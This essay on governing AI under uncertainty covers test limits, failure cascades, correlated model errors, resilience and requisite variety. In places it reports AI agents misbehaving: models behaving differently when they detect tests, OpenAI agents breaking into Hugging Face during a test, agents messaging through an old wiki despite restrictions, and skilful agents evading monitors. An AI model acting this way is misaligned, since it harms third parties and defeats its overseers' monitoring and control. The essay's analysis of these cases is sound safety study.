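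But training's success at arithmetic doesn't show that it also favours honesty. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a preference for simple rules could lead a model to a less well-aligned shortcut. Arvan's example also becomes more worrying if the trigger is the absence of a test instead of a date, because training can reward behaviour that depends on whether the model is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if models can recognise tests, their behaviour during tests may not distinguish an aligned model from a misaligned one. The paper accepts that tests can still limit what a model does in the conditions they cover.

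The limits of testing can be calculated. CFG gives the example of a model that never lies in a hundred tests, and says this proves only that it didn't lie in those hundred scenarios. If the scenarios are a random sample of real use, the result supports a stronger conclusion, because a model that lied in more than 3 per cent of cases would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all hundred. To show with the same confidence that a model lies less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million tests without a lie. At a rate of one in a million, a service with a hundred million uses a day could still produce a hundred lies a day. The calculation fails if the model behaves differently when tested, or if its later use differs from the sample.

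Arvan proposes treating AI systems as societies treat people, with policing and social practices that encourage good behaviour and deter bad. But relying on a deterrent also means predicting from past behaviour that it will work again. If evidence about a model's behaviour could never support a prediction, evidence that the model responds to deterrents could not support one either. His argument is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof, but it does not justify preferring policing to testing.

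### What a plan can rely on

Premise 4 is true of the details people most want to know, such as the month in which a dangerous ability will arrive, which products firms will adopt, or what a thousand agents will invent, but it is not true of general trends. A regulator who knows that the leading models gain about 15 index points a year could order a full set of tests after every 5 points and hire enough staff to run them about three times a year. If progress sped up, the tests would come sooner without a change to the rule, although the staff might struggle to keep up.

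The trend would not predict the worst incident of the year, so a regulator could not use it to decide how much money to keep for emergencies. It also would not help much with a list of high-risk uses like the one in the EU's AI Act. According to Premise 5, planned control needs forecasts, but how much this counts against a plan depends on which forecasts the plan needs. The testing schedule needs one number that has been fairly steady since 2024, but nobody seems to know enough to write a list of uses that will still be right in five years.

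## Coupling: how one failure spreads to others

Under premise 5, planned control needs separable parts as well as forecasts, so that a regulator can approve one part without knowing much about the others. How separable the parts are depends on coupling, meaning how directly and quickly a change in one part affects another. Coupling between rooms in Simon's building was low because heat took days to pass through the walls.

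### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow put coupling at the centre of his theory of accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His best-known case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed. The light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators then cut the emergency water supply because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it actually had too little.

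Each of these faults was minor, and Perrow looked for the explanation in how they combined. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not intend and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. If a system is complex but loosely coupled, the staff have time to work out what is going wrong. Faults spread fast in a simple, tightly coupled system, but along paths the designers can prepare for. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, some combination of faults will eventually develop faster than the staff can respond. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

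His grid sorts technologies and organisations by the two properties. These are some of his examples:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (linear) interactions | Post offices, most manufacturing | Dams, rail transport |
| Complex interactions | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |

Perrow thought that better management could not make systems safe if they were both tightly coupled and complex. Such systems need central command, so that everyone carries out a rehearsed response at once, but they also need people on the spot who are free to improvise when parts interact in unexpected ways. Backup equipment adds more parts that can interact. He wanted society to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which somebody has to decide in advance, rather than learn from accidents as they happen.

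### The reply from aircraft carriers

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, then at Berkeley, studied organisations that ought to have had frequent disasters and didn't, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, jets land and take off close to fuel and weapons, with a young crew that changes constantly. The researchers found that crews switched between the two styles of command that Perrow thought incompatible. They followed rank in routine matters, but in dangerous moments whoever knew most made the decision, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. People watched one another's work, and officers rewarded those who reported their own mistakes.

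A follower of Perrow can answer that these systems are less tightly coupled than they look, since a pilot can abandon a landing and try again, and a controller can hold aircraft on the ground. The dispute is hard to settle because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, so either side can reclassify a system after the event. For instance, Perrow did not count the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger as a normal accident, because engineers had warned about the seal that failed.

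Clean records don't settle the dispute either. If twelve ships sail for thirty years without a disaster, that rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one disaster per 120 ship-years. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied the history of US nuclear weapons and found many close calls but no accidental nuclear war. One side can attribute that record to good organisation and the other to luck.

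A narrower version of Perrow's claim can be tested by changing the coupling, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how far a fault spreads. This is hardly possible with reactors, but it takes few resources with groups of AI agents.

### How far one failure spreads

Suppose each failure triggers R others on average. The first failure leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

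1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The total is 2 at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. At R = 1 it has no limit except, in practice, the size of the system.

It is hard to tell from small incidents that R is close to 1. If each failure can spread to many parts, with a small chance of reaching any one of them, 41 per cent of failures trigger no others when R is 0.9, and 37 per cent when it is 0.99. An inspector who counted the failures that didn't spread could barely tell the two systems apart, although the average cascade is ten times larger in the second. A planner who knows only that R is between 0.85 and 0.95 has to prepare for an average cascade of between about 7 and 20 failures. It makes more sense to push R well below 1, by adding delays or removing connections, than to keep refining the estimate. Halving R from 0.9 to 0.45 cuts the average cascade from 10 failures to fewer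 than 2.

The formula assumes that R stays the same as the damage grows, but this assumption can fail when two networks depend on each other. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, use the example of power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need power. In their model, each station depends on one computer and each computer on one station. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. Removing some nodes cuts off others and disables their partners, which cuts off more nodes in the other network, and this repeats until no more nodes fail.

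A single random network has a large connected cluster if its nodes average more than one link each. For the interdependent pair, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated a minimum of about 2.45. With an average of four links, a single network keeps its large cluster until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes, whereas the pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31 per cent to almost zero. Highly connected nodes protect a single network against random failures, but they become a weakness in the pair because each may depend on a partner with hardly any links.

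These figures come from strict assumptions: the links are random, every node needs its partner, small clusters are useless, and nobody repairs anything. The second assumption is false for a hospital with a backup generator. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up, shows that if few enough nodes need a partner, the network declines gradually instead of collapsing suddenly. The model is therefore a good reason to ask what each part of a system depends on, but its figures are unreliable as safety margins for any real system.

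### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US market regulators CFTC and SEC, reconstructs a real case in which a failure spread rapidly through automated trading. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

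High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought much of what was sold early on. They then began passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves, which the inquiry called a "hot-potato" effect (reprinted in Mother Jones, 2010). This raised the trading volume, and the selling program, which set its pace by volume, sold faster. By 2:45:28, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The price had just dropped 12.75 points, slightly over 1 per cent, in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), who ran the futures exchange's parent company.

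The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds, and the futures price steadied when trading resumed. But the disruption had already spread to individual shares and funds. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their levels a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined the trading records of every account in that futures market. They found that high-frequency traders' holdings responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. All the short-term middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. This fits premise 2, since the fast traders failed as a group while each kept to its usual habits. The findings also suggest that a planner could have compared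 the largest likely sale with the middlemen's usual holdings beforehand, as a check. Researchers still dispute the selling program's role, and US authorities later prosecuted a London trader for manipulating the same market that day.

### What trading halts have achieved

Regulators responded by loosening the coupling. Under a scheme the SEC approved as a pilot in 2012, US exchanges stop shares from trading outside a band around their average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's shares, the band is usually 5 per cent either way. If the best price on offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 10,763 such pauses in 2025, up from 8,787 in 2024. About one in nine episodes at the edge of a band led to a pause, because the others cleared within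 15 seconds.

The committee, which represents the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, sees no need to change the bands. The figures show that the mechanism works routinely, but they don't show how many crashes it has prevented. The bands don't yet apply overnight, although exchanges plan to begin overnight trading in December 2026.

On 24 August 2015, safeguards on shares disrupted the market for exchange-traded funds. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that prices were already falling hard before the market opened. The safeguards then kept nearly half of the shares held by the funds from starting to trade on time in New York. Without those share prices, traders struggled to value the funds, whose own prices plunged and set off 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

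Evidence is mixed on the separate market-wide halts, which were triggered four times in March 2020. The exchanges' trade body, WFE, found that selling pressure eased afterwards and that traders did not rush to sell just before a halt. But Investment Executive reported that the gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which makes trading more expensive. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls seemed to speed up as they neared the threshold for a halt. The prospect of a halt might have frightened traders into selling, or prices might just have been falling fast on those days anyway.

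### How errors spread among AI agents

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how one error spreads through teams of language-model agents. Using six common software frameworks for running such teams, they planted a false statement, an outdated notice about where to find some data, in the first agent's instructions and counted the agents that relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent relied on it by the end, even in some teams with an agent assigned to review the work.

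How far an error spread depended heavily on how the team was arranged. In two frameworks where a supervisor passes messages between workers, an error planted in the supervisor reached the whole team. The supervisor limited the spread of errors planted in a worker, which reached 10 per cent of the team in one framework and 16 per cent in the other.

To describe the spread, Xie and colleagues borrowed a model from the study of epidemics. An error held by few agents tends to grow if

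β × ρ > δ,

where β is the chance that an agent picks up the error from one message, δ is the chance that an agent holding it drops it in a given round, and ρ measures how connected the team is. If every agent reads messages from k others, ρ equals k. The ratio βρ/δ then plays the part of R. In the team without a centre, the best fit was a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. If each agent there read messages from two others, the ratio would be about 30, and agents would have to drop nearly three quarters of their errors every round to bring it below 1. The condition has a blind spot, because ρ is 0 in a strictly one-way chain, yet an error at the start can still travel to the end.

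The planted notice was a severe test because agents have good reason to trust their instructions. When the researchers put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it usually spoiled the final result in less than 12 per cent of runs. Errors can also shrink as agents pass work along, so *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures both recovery and amplification, using 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three.

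Xie and colleagues also built a checking program that sits between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims, blocks those that contradict an established record, and can look for outside evidence on doubtful ones. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. Full checking takes a lot of computation, so one setting verifies doubtful claims only when they come from agents whose messages many others read, and the lightest setting passes doubtful claims on with a warning label. Separating the agents altogether would also stop errors from spreading, but the agents would then do badly at tasks like the crafting game that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested.

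### Safeguards with a shared blind spot

Parts of a system can also fail together without affecting one another. Suppose an AI product has three safeguards, each of which misses 1 per cent of dangerous cases. If they fail independently, the probability that all three miss a given case is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose a shared blind spot makes all three miss the same one case in every thousand, while each still misses 1 per cent overall. Testing each safeguard separately would show the same miss rate as before, but a million dangerous cases would produce about 1,000 joint failures instead of one.

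A fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would hardly change that number, but one that missed 10 per cent of cases and lacked the blind spot would cut it to about 100. Someone adding a safeguard should therefore care more about how it fails than how often. This is a problem for regulators whose certificates record only failure rates.

AI developers commonly use one model to check another, so it matters whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.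 Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical up to scale. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If forecasters are equally good and unbiased, averaging three of them leaves (1 + 2r)/3 of the expected squared error of one, where r is the correlation. That is 85 per cent for the three models at 0.77, and 47 per cent for three people at 0.2. The comparison is rough, because the human range comes from other research and an outcome that surprises everybody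 pushes all errors in the same direction. Stronger models have replaced these three, but the leaderboard evidence suggests that greater accuracy would make shared mistakes more common.

Some diversity is still better than none. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that used language models to rank real CVs for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If all the firms used one model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, the figure was about 20 per cent. It would have been 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, but random ranking ignores suitability, and some of the applicants who got no interview were presumably unsuited to the job. The drawback of diversity is that some firms have to use a less accurate model than the best available.

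### Common suppliers

Separate firms can also fail together because they rent the same computers. David Woods, an engineer who studies how people and automation fail together, used the outage at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 as his benchmark in a talk for safety researchers, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025). More large outages followed within about a month, including at Microsoft's Azure and the internet company Cloudflare. Woods describes the pattern as one breakdown, in one layer of one provider, that stops critical services for many apparently unrelated customers.

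Woods doesn't claim that AI caused these outages, and his slides don't measure how far they spread. His evidence on automation comes from a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which found that hidden connections in an aircraft with many automated systems can make backup equipment part of a single point of failure. The shared software store in the Hugging Face incident similarly created a hidden connection between agents that were supposed to be separate. Woods also rejects the label "complex adaptive systems". He writes "GCA, not CAS", where GCA stands for growth, complexification and adaptation. He mostly recommends engineering, including tests of how well people and software agents coordinate when something disrupts their work.

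A firm that runs its AI agents on two clouds has to pay for both and keep them synchronized. Using two clouds protects the firm only if they have no supplier in common, which it may be unable to find out. The firm also has little reason to worry about failing when its competitors do, since customers rarely leave a company over an outage that affected its competitors too. A regulator does have reason to worry about simultaneous failures, and can ask all providers of important services which models and clouds they depend on. This is an ordinary planning measure that doesn't require predicting which supplier will fail.

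## Error tolerance: when learning from mistakes is safe

Adaptive governance depends on premise 6, that people can survive the errors the regulator is meant to learn from. Whether they can depends on how far a failure spreads, whether the system keeps working in the meantime, and whether anyone can repair the damage.

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to approve refunds. The agent is reliable if it rarely approves a wrong one, and robust if misspelled requests or a holiday rush don't change its decisions. The shop is error tolerant if somebody notices the wrong refunds and recovers the money while business carries on. An agent that makes one $50 mistake in every 100 refunds costs the shop an average of 50 cents per refund. An agent that makes one mistake in every 10,000 refunds, but empties a $1 million account each time, costs an average of $100 per refund. The second agent's errors therefore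 cost two hundred times as much, even though it makes them a hundredth as often. The shop could also learn from the first agent's mistakes within days, whereas the second agent's first mistake might bankrupt the shop.

### Which errors can a system tolerate?

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. All nodes in the first had roughly the same number of links, while most nodes in the second had only a few and a small number of hubs had a great many. The researchers removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained.

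When they removed up to 5 per cent of the nodes at random, distances in the network with hubs did not change, while distances in the even network grew steadily. When they removed the best-connected 5 per cent instead, distances in the network with hubs doubled. Distances in the even network grew about as much as under random removal, because it had no hubs. As they removed more of the best-connected nodes, the network with hubs broke into fragments after losing about 18 per cent of its nodes, and the even network after losing about 28 per cent.

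Random failures mostly hit nodes with few links, because most nodes have few links. If a network depends on five hubs and each node has a 5 per cent chance of failing, there is a 77 per cent chance that all five survive. An attacker would remove the hubs first. Albert and colleagues found the same contrast in a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5 per cent of the nodes at random had no effect on distances between nodes, although this was more than seven times the usual failure rate of internet routers. Removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled distances, and at about 3 per cent the network broke up. The map is more than 25 years old, and Albert and colleagues counted connections without testing whether the remaining ones could carry the extra traffic.

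*Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review by Albert and Barabási, calls a network "error tolerant (or robust)" if most of it stays connected after losing some nodes. But a network can tolerate random failures without tolerating attacks, so a claim of tolerance is incomplete unless it specifies the type of error. This matters for AI because an agent that searches for a way into a computer system behaves like an attacker, and years of harmless random breakdowns are poor evidence of how the system would withstand an attack. A foundation model is also a kind of hub for the products built on it.

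### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy in small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He thought nobody facing a complicated problem could settle their aims, list every possible policy and work out all the consequences, as textbooks of the time recommended. In practice officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and he thought they were right to. An official who moves in small steps can draw on experience of similar steps, check one prediction before making the next, and correct a mistake fairly quickly. Lindblom admitted that she may miss an excellent policy because it differs too much from the current one.

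His defence assumes that small steps usually have small effects. In Granovetter's crowd, changing one person's threshold by one cut the number of rioters from a hundred to one. If AI systems and their users behave like that crowd, the complexity argument counts against muddling through as well as planning.

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) for reforming one institution at a time instead of redesigning a whole society. If a new health insurance scheme fails, the damage is limited and the government can adjust the scheme. Popper added that a reform has to be small enough for people to tell which change had which effect, and that they have to be free to complain, or the government won't learn of its mistakes. When a developer gives a new model to all its customers on the same day, thousands of uses change at once, which makes it hard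 to tell which change had which effect.

Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, defended trial and error in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated four days after the accident at Three Mile Island. He attacked the demand that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error. Early versions of a technology are rarely reliable, he wrote, but people have to build them to learn how to make later ones better. He also argued that possible dangers far outnumber those that have occurred, so a society that tries to guard against all of them uses up the resources it would need to deal with a surprise. Small producers can't afford the precautions, so a few large organisations take over, and their uniform response to a surprise is likely to be wrong.

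Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience, and he wanted a balance between them. He accepted that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond. He thought planners should guard against the most likely or most dangerous threats and deal with the others when they happen. He considered variety essential to this approach, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. An economy in which most AI products depend on a few models would also lack that variety.

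Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm but holds that resilience is usually better. According to *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book, society gains knowledge when very large numbers of people take small risks and some of them are harmed. The argument depends on the risks being small, since each failure has to leave most people able to learn from it.

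The condition that matters most for AI comes from *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978). Wildavsky and Weiner write that a society that believes the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. People who fear catastrophe from AI can accept this rule as it stands. They disagree with Wildavsky's followers about whether AI is such a case.

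### Resilience to AI misuse

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that "normal" does not mean predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society better at withstanding harm, and oppose trying to keep powerful AI away from everyone who might misuse it.

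Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who looks up an employee on social media, uses AI to write a persuasive email that tricks the employee into revealing a password, and then uses the password to get in. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether it is for fraud or marketing, so a model that refused everything open to misuse would refuse much honest work. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training stop more of these attacks than model refusals would, whether a person or a model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms targeted Microsoft Windows because so many machines ran it.

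Resilience in this sense still requires a plan, because it means acting before the harm in order to limit it. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions such as the free press;
- building up research and expertise in government;
- early warning, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and defences against known risks;
- spreading power over AI, for example through openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

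They admit that the last group could make a superintelligent AI system harder to control. They still recommend it, cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course. Like the networks with hubs, an arrangement can tolerate one kind of failure well and be weak against another.

The journalist Derek Thompson raises a different objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He argues that new abilities and risks emerge in AI that even its developers don't know about, so governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Controls on nuclear weapons work, to some extent, because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they say that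 openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore give governments a few months, which they should use to strengthen defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have done little to build this resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they don't think the US federal government is good at these things. They name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that lack adequate defences. A government that permits errors on the grounds that society can absorb them therefore has to check that this is true.

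*AI Is Not Normal Technology* criticises their reasoning but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

The incidents of 2026 tested Narayanan and Kapoor's views more directly. In 2025 they had argued that a system with dangerously literal goals would fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had trusted them with access. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies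 would take basic precautions. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to invest more in AI control, meaning safeguards around a model instead of changes to the model itself.

### When the first serious error may be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known critic of relying on trial and error for advanced AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he accepts that people could probably learn to build a safe superintelligent system if they had unlimited attempts. But he argues that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so no one would be left to learn from the first serious failure.

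Even a small chance of ruin adds up over many attempts. If each trial carries a chance p of ruin, independently of the others, the chance of surviving n trials is

(1 − p)^n.

If each of 100 trials has a 1 per cent chance of ruin, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving all 100, the risk per trial would have to be about 0.1 per cent.

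This calculation leaves out learning, which is the purpose of trial and error. It also leaves out any growth in the danger as AI systems become more capable. Both make a large difference:

| Risk of ruin, starting at 1 per cent | Chance of surviving 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Halves after every trial | 98 per cent |
| Falls by a hundredth of its value after every trial | 53 per cent |
| Stays the same | 37 per cent |
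| Rises by a hundredth of its value after every trial | 18 per cent |

Trial and error is fairly safe in the first case, where people learn quickly. In the last case, they may learn something from every trial, but more slowly than the danger grows.

Nobody knows which row applies to AI, or whether 1 per cent is close to the right starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model for estimating such a risk, and that experts' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. This is an equally good reason to distrust confident forecasts of doom and claims that the risk is low enough for a hundred trials.

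They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the matter. Astronomers can measure an asteroid without making an impact more likely, but some facts about an AI system may come to light only when somebody runs it, and that run is itself a trial that could go wrong.

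Wildavsky objected to extra caution in such cases. A risk assessment already weighs each outcome by how bad it is, he wrote, so being "conservative" on top of that merely adds the assessor's own preference. This is fair if the assessment includes all the harm ruin would do, including the loss of all later trials and whatever people would have learned from them.

Yudkowsky's objection holds only if a single error causes damage too quickly to stop, nobody can undo that damage, and earlier failures gave too little warning of it.

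Even without a sudden jump in what AI can do, an error can cause damage too quickly for anyone to discover and stop it in time. According to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, ten days after they first got in and five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. A more destructive attack could have been over by then. Physical harm usually takes longer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical know-how, and defenders could intervene at each of these steps.

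Many errors are irreversible but not ruinous. Once a developer has published a model's weights, for instance, it can't get the copies back, but people can still defend themselves against whoever uses them. An error is ruinous only if people lose the ability to respond at all, and none of the 2026 incidents came close to that. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be gradual but irreversible. It would also be hard to handle by trial and error, because no single event would reveal the mistake.

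The hardest dispute to resolve is whether there will be warning before a serious failure. Yudkowsky expects methods that work on weak systems to fail on a system strong enough to overpower its overseers, because weak systems never had that option. Narayanan and Kapoor think the 2026 incidents support the opposite view, since the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* uses environmental scares to argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

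Learning from the agents that people catch can mislead, because these are mostly the ones that are bad at hiding their misbehaviour. Suppose 90 agents misbehave clumsily and 10 skilfully, and monitors catch 80 per cent of the clumsy ones and 10 per cent of the skilful ones. The records would show 72 clumsy agents and one skilful one. An official who relied on the records would think that about one misbehaving agent in 73 was skilful, when the true figure was one in ten. The share of skilful agents would presumably rise as models improved, and the records would be slow to reflect the change.

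Nobody can safely test whether small failures resemble a catastrophic one, but developers can test part of the question. A developer could build a monitor after one generation of AI agents fails, then measure how much misbehaviour it catches in the next generation when testers have told those agents to hide what they are doing. A catch rate that stayed steady over several generations would strengthen the case for learning from small failures, while a steep fall would support Yudkowsky's view.

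### What people learned from surviving the 2026 incidents

Society tolerated the Hugging Face incident in the ordinary sense. 80,000 Hours, which considers loss of control over AI the world's most pressing problem, says that neither this incident nor the similar ones it describes did significant damage. The responses it lists include questions from Congress, an industry pledge and disclosures by two other AI companies. The outside investigators published a 91-page report. This is much what Wildavsky would have hoped for, because the error did limited harm and taught many people something.

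But some of the learning depended on OpenAI voluntarily publishing details that, as the technology newsletter Platformer points out, it was not required to make public. Had the company kept them private, the error would have been just as survivable, but others would have learned far less from it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that details of other episodes emerged only in September, including one in which agents used an old wiki to exchange messages despite restrictions on doing so.

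The survival record is also short. If ten incidents counted as independent trials, surviving all of them would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance of ruin above about 26 per cent per incident. Nobody thinks the July break-in carried a risk anywhere near that high. That judgement rests on what investigators know about the agents' aims and abilities, and the fact that people survived adds little to it.

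The agents' known aims also limit the lesson. Hugging Face survived an attack by agents that were mostly trying to find out how a test was scored. An attack by agents trying to do as much damage as possible would be a different kind of error, as different as removing the hubs in a network is from random failure, and the incident is weak evidence about how that would end. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, who doubts that another warning this clear will come in time.

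## Feedback and variety: what control requires when prediction fails

According to premises 4 and 5, planned control needs forecasts that nobody can make. Even if both are true, people may still be able to control AI, because a controller can often measure and correct instead of predicting, as a thermostat does. One can calculate how well this method works and when it stops working.

### Correcting without predicting

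Suppose a heating and cooling system reads the temperature every hour and removes a share k of the gap between the reading and the target. Meanwhile the weather pushes the temperature up or down by an unknown amount d. The gap e changes from one hour to the next like this:

e(t+1) = (1 − k) × e(t) + d(t).

If k is 0.5 and the weather never pushes by more than 2 degrees an hour, a gap that starts within 4 degrees stays within 4 degrees, because half of 4 is 2 and the weather adds at most 2 more. The owner needs to know how large a push can be, but not when it will come or in which direction.

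Feedback does need some knowledge of cause and effect. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) draw on Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. A thermostat's model is little more than the fact that heaters warm rooms, but a thermostat wired backwards would keep heating a hot room. An official who orders tougher safety tests assumes that they lead to safer AI models, but developers may end up with models that are only better at recognising tests.

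Feedback also depends on measuring the right thing. A thermostat above a radiator keeps that corner at 20 degrees while the rest of the room stays cold. Because feedback starts only after something has gone wrong, it does not protect against an error that is ruinous the first time.

### Twelve disturbances and three responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) worked out how many different responses a controller needs. He called the number of distinct possibilities "variety", and his result is known as the law of requisite variety. In its simplest form, a disturbance occurs, the controller sees it and picks a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. The law applies only when different disturbances would give different outcomes under the same response.

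A controller with 3 responses to 12 disturbances can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 4. Each response can turn at most one disturbance into any given outcome, so three responses can bring at most three disturbances to the same outcome, and 12 disturbances must lead to at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes. For example, suppose a disturbance sets the hour hand of a clock to any of the twelve hours, and the controller can move it forward by 0, 4 or 8 hours. She can always bring it to 1, 2, 3 or 4 o'clock, but she can't narrow the range any further.

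The controller can add responses or reduce the number of disturbances. With twelve different moves, she could always bring the hand to 12 o'clock. Her original three moves would be enough to always bring it to 1 o'clock if disturbances only set it to 1, 5 or 9.

For a regulator, adding responses means having options besides a fine or a ban, such as ordering a repair or restricting a product to certain customers. It also means employing people who can tell which problem calls for which response. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only what it will do counts towards control. A heater never run at full power is no better in a blizzard than a smaller one. New York City likewise hardly used its powers under its law on AI hiring tools.

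Reducing disturbances means limiting what can happen, for instance by keeping agents apart or allowing a product only for certain uses. Officials have to do this beforehand, so Ashby's law supports some planning. But such limits also rule out harmless and valuable uses.

Ashby's law is "a very simple theorem of information theory", according to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, a page of notes on his work. Ashby's later paper *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) related the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove from a message. Experience cannot refute a theorem, but the theorem's condition may not hold in a particular case. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that buffers reduce variety without any active response. Thick walls, for example, keep a room at much the same temperature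 on cold and mild nights.

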